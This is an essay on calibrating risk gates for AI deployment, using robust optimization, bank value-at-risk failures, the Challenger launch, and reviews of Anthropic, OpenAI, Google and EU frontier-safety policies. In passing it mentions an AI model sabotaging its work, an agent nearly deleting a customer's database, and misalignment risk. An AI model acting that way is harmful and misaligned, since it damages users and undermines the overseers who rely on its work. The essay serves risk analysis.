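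The first way is to treat δ like any other setting in machine learning and choose the value with the best average result on resampled data. This method gave δ = 0. But δ = 3 would cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% while lowering its average by 0.07%, as estimated from the same resampled data.

This is because settings chosen with δ = 0 maximize the average result, and near a maximum the average changes little. A small step of size δ lowers it in proportion to δ². Variance is generally not at its minimum at these settings, so it falls in proportion to δ. Halving a small δ therefore halves the reduction in variance but cuts the loss in the average to a quarter. A search that maximizes only the average will not make this trade, even though the first small steps lower the average very little.

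Small samples can obscure this. In a second example, which classifies breast tumours, δ = 0.2 improved the average by 1.1% and cut the variance by 33%. But the improvement in the average comes from a side effect that vanishes as the data grow and can also make the average worse.

The second common method is to make the ambiguity set large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio example, these levels correspond to δ = 55, 58 and 63, while Gotoh and colleagues consider values between 2 and 5 reasonable. All three levels were far too cautious, and the choice between them hardly mattered. In three later periods of 50 months, the resulting portfolios had low variance but gave up a lot of expected utility. A set that must contain the whole distribution has to allow for many errors that don't affect the decision.

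The range of 2 to 5 comes from a plot of average against variance. For each δ, the plot uses the settings that are best on each bootstrap sample, scored on the original data. The 42% is a bootstrap estimate of this kind.

The worst-case rule worked well here, but both usual ways of calibrating it failed, in opposite directions. The first failure is probably more dangerous for an AI gate. Suppose an operator tunes a gate on 10,000 recorded actions, each worth 1, none of which did harm. A gate that stops 2% of them loses 200 and prevents no harm, so the best setting on this record is no gate. Plotting the variance doesn't help either, because the record contains no disasters. The operator has to add failures, by planting them in the test episodes or by assigning a loss to near misses.

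### When planning for the worst is provably best

In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) prove that one form of DRO predicts the lowest losses of any method that keeps the optimizer's curse within a set limit. The limit applies to the probability of what they call disappointment, when the true expected loss of the chosen option is higher than predicted. This probability must shrink at least as fast as e^(−rT) as the number of tests T grows, whatever the true distribution is.

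The answer is to predict the worst expected loss over every distribution whose relative entropy from the observed one is at most r. This works because, by Sanov's theorem, the chance that T tests drawn from the true distribution P look like another distribution Q is roughly e^(−T × D), where D is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P. If a method leaves out some P within r of the observed distribution, the expected loss will exceed its prediction too often when that P is true. Distributions further away would produce the observed data too rarely to matter, so guarding against them is unnecessary. When r is small, the prediction exceeds the average observed loss by about √(2r) times the standard deviation of the observed losses.

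This version of relative entropy allows unseen outcomes. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, and a record without failures, the predicted harm probability is 1 − e^(−r). If the operator sets r so that e^(−rT) = 0.05, this probability equals the exact 95% upper confidence limit that the rule of three approximates.

The optimality result holds only under conditions that matter for gates. The tests must be independent draws from the true distribution, and the list of possible outcomes must be finite. The operator chooses r, and the theorem provides no method for choosing it. The theorem also keeps r fixed as T grows, so further clean tests never lower the predicted harm probability. It does not cover rules that shrink r as tests accumulate, such as the rule of three.

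Finally, the theorem concerns only the rate at which disappointment becomes rarer. Choosing the best of ten models can make disappointment about ten times as likely, but ten times e^(−rT) shrinks at the same rate as e^(−rT). The theorem therefore does not capture the difference between 4.9% and 40% in the opening example, which is what matters to a developer with 300 tests.

*A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2021) relaxes the first condition to cover some kinds of data in which each observation depends on earlier ones, such as records of a system that moves at random between a fixed number of states. The right shape of the ambiguity set then depends on how the process generates data. The true process must still belong to a family that the analyst has specified, so the framework does not cover an attacker who changes tactics or a customer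 base that nobody foresaw.

Two papers from 2026 adapt the ambiguity set to circumstances. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) uses a neural network to forecast share returns and set the radius of a Wasserstein ball for each day, with a larger radius when markets are turbulent. In a test on 20 American shares over 515 trading days, this method earned 26.3% a year, compared with 6.9% for equal weighting. A portfolio based on the same kind of forecasts but without the ball lost 25.2% a year, much as Michaud would have predicted. Using a fixed radius earned slightly more, 27.5% a year, but that radius was nearly 50% larger than the network's average.

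The learned radius was meant to cover the forecast error on 90% of days but covered it on about 76%, because the training also rewarded small radii and good returns. When Guo removed the part of the training that compares the radius with actual errors, the radius collapsed to 1, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money. A gate that learns its own margin needs that comparison in its training, and someone should check its coverage separately from its performance.

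Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, let the set of distributions depend on the decision. A shop that raises a price changes the demand for that product, so a set built around past demand is centred on the wrong values. On benchmark problems, accounting for this effect reduced disappointment by up to 65% on average, but the calculations took 2 to 25 times as long. Deployment decisions have similar effects. Publishing a model's weights attracts different users than offering it through a monitored interface, so a release gate should use a separate set of distributions for each option.

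### Bank limits that broke all at once

Banks provide the longest public record of a quantile rule in daily use. From the late 1990s, international rules let large banks use their own estimates of 99% value at risk, the loss they expected to exceed on one trading day in a hundred, to set the capital they held against trading losses. Supervisors could then count the days on which losses exceeded the estimate.

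In *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien examined six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Most of the value-at-risk limits were too wide and were breached less often than the stated 1%. But the breaches clustered, notably in the market turmoil after Russia's default in August 1998, and some losses went far beyond the limit. A simple statistical model that used only each bank's recent profits and losses gave lower limits on average and followed changes in risk better.

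A fixed limit can be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones, even if its overall breach rate is correct. Suppose daily losses follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on the 90% of days that are calm and 3 on the rest. A fixed limit of 3.85 is breached on 1% of all days. The breach rate is about one in 17,000 on calm days, so a calm year would normally have no breaches. On turbulent days it is one in ten, which would mean about 25 breaches in a turbulent year. A limit of 2.33 on calm days and 6.98 on turbulent days would have a 1% breach rate in both conditions, and would average only 2.79.

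In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (2008), Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang counted two breaches in 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks, where a correct 99% limit would have produced 74. During the mortgage crisis, UBS reported 29 breaches in 2007, and Deutsche Bank reported 12 in 2007 and 35 in 2008, although a bank should expect only two or three a year. If breaches were independent, with a 1% probability each day, even 12 in a year would happen less than once in 90,000 years.

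Much of the problem came from the models' inputs. The data came from calm years, and some positions were barely included. UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that it had insured certain mortgage securities against the first few per cent of losses. Past prices suggested that this was enough, so the bank treated the securities as fully hedged, and they appeared almost riskless in its risk figures. UBS lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007.

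The rule also contributed, because traders with a value-at-risk limit had a reason to hold securities whose losses lay beyond the quantile. The supervisors' check was weak too, since the Basel Committee's rules treated up to four breaches in 250 days as no cause for concern. A bank whose true breach rate was 2%, twice the permitted rate, would pass that check 44% of the time. Because breaches could raise a bank's capital requirement, banks also had a reason to report value-at-risk estimates so high that supervisors could learn little from the number of breaches.

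The Basel Committee's 2016 market-risk standard replaced 99% value at risk with 97.5% CVaR, which bankers call expected shortfall. If losses follow a bell curve, the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change mainly affects positions with rare large losses.

The same standard requires banks to calibrate the figure to a period of severe stress. In the example with calm and turbulent days, switching to the better measure while keeping the same data raises the required figure only from 3.85 to 3.93. Using only the turbulent days raises it to 7.01.

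The reform kept value at risk for checking the models because counting breaches of a quantile is easier than checking an average of rare losses. An AI gate that limits CVaR could also count quantile breaches. The operator should count them by week and by type of task as well as in total. Twenty breaches in one week give the same annual rate as twenty spread over a year, but the cluster means that conditions have changed and the gate has not. The gate should then tighten without waiting for the year's total.

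Early in 2012, a JPMorgan Chase trading unit in London was breaching its value-at-risk limit. The bank introduced a new risk model that roughly halved the unit's measured risk, and the unit went on to lose about $6.2 billion. A developer whose AI model fails a deployment gate will be similarly tempted to revise the risk score, so any revised score should have to pass a test on past cases before it is used in a pending one.

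### One in 100 or one in 100,000

When a gate is meant to prevent rare disasters, counting breaches cannot show that it is miscalibrated until a disaster has happened. The Space Shuttle programme had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that management's figure implied only one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches.

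The 24 successful flights hardly helped to decide whether the risk of failure was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Such a run has a 79% chance of happening at the higher risk and is almost certain at the lower one, and it puts the 95% upper limit on the risk at about 12%. The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets favoured the higher figure: about one in 25 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. Feynman thought that mature rockets built with special care might achieve a failure rate of 1 in 100, but probably not 1 in 1,000.

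The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, a rate of 1 in 68. A later NASA analysis put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers had underestimated the risk of the flights of their own time.

Any of the three rules would have exposed the danger if it had used both estimates. With equal weights, the average of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, and the 95% quantile and the worst case are both 1 in 100. Even a manager who gave the engineers' figure a weight of only 10% would have got about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the official risk. The fault was in the inputs, because the engineers' estimate did not reach the decision-makers in a form that affected the decision. An AI developer can guard against this by recording each team's estimate separately and requiring a written reason for dropping one.

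Managers also misread near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints on several earlier flights. In one case the erosion went a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Those flights were close to disaster in the Wasserstein sense, but the programme counted them as successes. Likewise, if an agent nearly deletes a customer's database and stops because of an unrelated error, the near miss should count against the agent.

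The overall rate also hid how much the risk depended on temperature. Before the launch, engineers and managers studied mainly the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. The pattern was clear once the undamaged flights were included, because all four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) used the full record to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature that morning, compared with about 2% at 60°F. A gate that used one failure rate for every launch would have missed this difference, just as one harm rate for all of an agent's actions hides the few circumstances in which it is dangerous.

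The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. They later testified that they had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas earlier reviews had required proof that it was safe. This changed the default from stop to go, though no one had decided to change it. The engineers could not prove the launch unsafe with the data they had, and their managers withdrew the recommendation.

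## What AI developers' and regulators' gates require today

Anthropic's release policy has shifted part of the burden of proof from those who want to release a model to those who want to wait. In 2025 the company had to show that a new model was too weak to need stronger safeguards. In 2026 it has to say whether it believes that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The burden shifted in the same direction before the *Challenger* launch, though Anthropic made its change openly and in writing.

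### From ruling danger out to finding it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) based its gate on what a model could do, not on how much harm it would cause. The policy listed capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons, and tied each one to a set of safeguards. Testers had to map the likely threats, test versions of the model without its safety training, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would. They also had to forecast how much the results would improve with further training. If testers could show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, the company could keep its existing safeguards. If they could not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

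Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was "unlikely to reach any relevant Capability Thresholds absent surprising advances" in widely available techniques. This was in effect a quantile rule about belief with no stated level, since "unlikely" could mean 5% or 30%. If a model failed that test, the company had to treat it as having the dangerous ability, which is a worst-case rule. The cautious gate of Bengio and colleagues has the same structure, since it excludes improbable theories and uses the worst case among the rest. However, its operator has to choose the cutoff, α, while Anthropic never stated one.

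Anthropic applied this clause on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. It had not established that the model was over the weapons threshold. It said it adopted the safeguards because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for this model, although it had been possible for earlier ones.

The decision looks like the result of a worst-case rule, but an expected-risk rule would probably have led to the same one, because the gate called for safeguards rather than a ban. Suppose the model would cause an average loss of 1,000 a year if it is over the threshold and none otherwise. Suppose also that safeguards costing 20 a year would prevent 90% of that loss. The safeguards are then worth adding if the model has more than a 20/900 chance, or about 2%, of being over the threshold. A company that can't rule the danger out presumably puts the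 chance higher than that.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set a numerical margin for error. Tests had to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) between the model and the threshold. The buffer was much like the radius of an ambiguity set. A year later Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and said that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It then dropped the number. The admission is fair, but the uncertainty that made the buffer hard to calculate was also the reason for having one.

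In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It determined that the model had not, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which covers much of what Anthropic would have had to address if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

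Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the threshold for automated AI research now counts as met "if we determine" that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. In November the non-profit evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. When the evidence is inconclusive in this way, the 2025 wording called for stricter safeguards, whereas the 2026 wording lets the company decide whether the threshold has been met. Two weeks after the review, Techkoll's *Anthropic har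 aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

### Weighing benefits, and other developers' models

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Each report must explain whether and why the company believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". This is the comparison behind the expected-risk rule, p ≤ B/H, but without values for p, B or H. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the decision. The new approach is better than the old one in that it accounts for what people lose when a developer holds a model back.

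The policy recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. Developers should make a "strong argument" that, for example, attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The nearest decision rule is a limit on an upper quantile of the added risk, because developers must be confident that the increase in probability is small. The policy doesn't specify how confident they must be or how large an increase is acceptable, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the standard unilaterally. Its promise to delay a highly capable model until it can make such an argument applies only if it has a clear lead. If all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match their safety.

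Anthropic explains that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. The policy therefore lets the company argue from marginal risk, the risk its own models add to what other developers' models already pose. This is the right comparison for a single decision, as it was for Nordhaus's asteroid, but it can go wrong when every developer uses it. Suppose that five developers have similar models, that any one of these would give attackers a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that releasing more than one adds no further risk. A developer whose rivals have already released theirs adds no risk by releasing its own, so all five can pass this test while the world faces a 10% risk.

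The policy has two partial remedies. Anthropic must say so if it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the board and a separate body of trustees must approve the risk report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after announcing the change and judging that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

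In its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, on balance prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. GovAI values the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

### What "low" means

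Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its conclusions in words. Expected harm from known misalignment (roughly, a model's pursuit of goals that its developer would reject) is "low", and misalignment that is severe, widespread and still unknown is "very unlikely". The blogger thezvi goes through the argument step by step in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In that argument, risk is the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is a sum over forms of misalignment, where each term is the chance that the form exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would miss.

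So the calculation is about a mean. Its result for the main pathways is "very low", but Anthropic rates the risk as "low" because it is unsure of the argument. A true mean would already include the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose the argument implies a harm probability of 0.001, Anthropic is 95% confident in it, and the probability is 0.1 if it fails. The mean is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595,

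or six times the figure from the argument alone. Moving up a grade might just give the correct mean, or it might add a margin on top of it. With verbal grades nobody can tell. thezvi agrees with the higher grade and points out that it could hardly have been lower, since Anthropic rates one component, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low" by itself.

People can also agree on a phrase without agreeing on the probability it expresses. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described asking colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in an estimate they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

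In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its grade of "very low" for the risk from automated research. Anthropic has since downgraded another February verdict. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company found that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in its contractors' conversations with its models. Neither a mean nor a quantile would have caught that error unless the estimate gave some weight to safeguards not running.

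### A limit on harm without a probability

OpenAI's 2025 framework is more specific about how much harm is too much. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before release. In terms of a chance constraint, P(L ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε, the framework sets the harm threshold b but not ε, the permitted probability of exceeding it. California's 2025 law on frontier models also sets a threshold without a permitted probability. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident.

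In 2025, OpenAI handled inconclusive evidence much as Anthropic did. When it launched ChatGPT agent that July, it treated the system as having High capability in biology, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI therefore added safeguards but still launched the system, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

Google DeepMind has kept the kind of buffer that Anthropic gave up. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, places an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that tests raise an alarm before a model reaches that level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and Google said that a revised model might reach it within the next few months. Before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level,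 a governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate. The framework does not specify an acceptable probability that a model reaches a critical level undetected, so the alert threshold could correspond to almost any quantile.

### The European safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Measure 3.4 of its safety chapter requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm to society. Permitted forms of estimate include a full probability distribution, a single word such as "moderate", and a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. If a developer reports a 1–5% chance of damage between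 €1 billion and €10 billion, the expected loss could be anything from €10 million to €500 million, and the Code does not specify which end of that range to use.

Measure 4.1 calls on developers to define measurable risk tiers, based at least on what a model can do, and to explain how they use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. That decision must include a "safety margin" that allows for later improvements in the model's capabilities, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, the record of similar assessments, and safeguards that someone disables or gets around. Under Measure 4.2, developers may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

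This is the most useful requirement in any of these texts, because it names errors that have occurred. A developer whose last report wrongly assumed that filters were running should widen its next margin. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and the appropriate size depends on the developer's starting estimate. On the three-theory belief, the most likely harm probability is 0.001 and the mean is 0.0038, so a developer who starts from the most likely value must multiply it by 3.8 to reach the mean. On the two-theory belief, the most likely value is again 0.001, but the factor is about 9. A developer who starts from the mean needs no margin for this purpose, and one who starts from an upper quantile may already have included more caution than the margin was meant to add.

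### Numerical limits and the case against them

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed limiting risk more directly. A risk threshold might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check reliably. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk.

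That compromise is sensible, but it still requires choosing a statistic, because the choice determines where the capability threshold goes. Suppose the harm a model adds is the product of three independent factors: the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success. Each factor has a lognormal distribution whose 95% quantile is ten times its median. Suppose also that the median estimate of harm doubles with every five points on a benchmark and reaches the limit at a score of 80.

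| Figure compared with the limit | Size relative to the median | Benchmark score at which it reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 80 |
| Mean | 19 | 59 |
| 95% quantile | 54 | 51 |
| Product of the three factors' 95% quantiles | 1,000 | 30 |

A model that scores 55 would pass if the limit applied to the median or the mean, but fail if it applied to the 95% quantile or the product.

Researchers can already produce the distributions that such a limit needs. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators break cyberattacks into steps and ask human experts and language models how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each step. They then use random simulation to combine the answers into a distribution of possible harm, from which a regulator can read the mean or any percentile. American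 nuclear regulators chose the mean for their safety goals, but no AI framework described here specifies which statistic to use.

Developers have reasons for avoiding numbers. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Such tests may miss new dangers or be needlessly strict, and the company found detailed lists of safeguards too rigid. It admits that if developers are asked for arguments instead, they may disagree about what makes a good argument, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments.

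These are good reasons not to fix the tests, but they apply less strongly to the risk limit, because a regulator can hold the acceptable level of risk constant while the methods of estimating it improve. Using a verbal grade also doesn't remove the uncertainty that makes a number hard to defend.

thezvi makes a different complaint. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold, and he wants companies to honour their thresholds even then, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons for an exception. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar when a decision is pending.

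Two of Anthropic's changes came shortly before it applied the revised rules. Eight days before it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In July 2026, a week before the assessment date in its August report, it revised the threshold for automated research. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if the speedup from AI tools only offsets a slowdown from other causes, however large that speedup is. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and they may be sound, but such timing can raise the suspicion that a developer changed a rule to suit a pending model. A developer could address this suspicion by applying both the old and the new wording to the model and publishing both results.

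### Proposals for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes American legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He writes that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small". If a law required a risk assessment without specifying which statistic to report, one developer could report a median and another could report a mean nineteen times as high for the same model.

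Congress may consider the proposal. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democratic leaders, who take control of Congress in January 2027, want a bill. They may still face resistance from the White House.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.4 lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, but sets no numerical risk level at which a pause must begin or may end.
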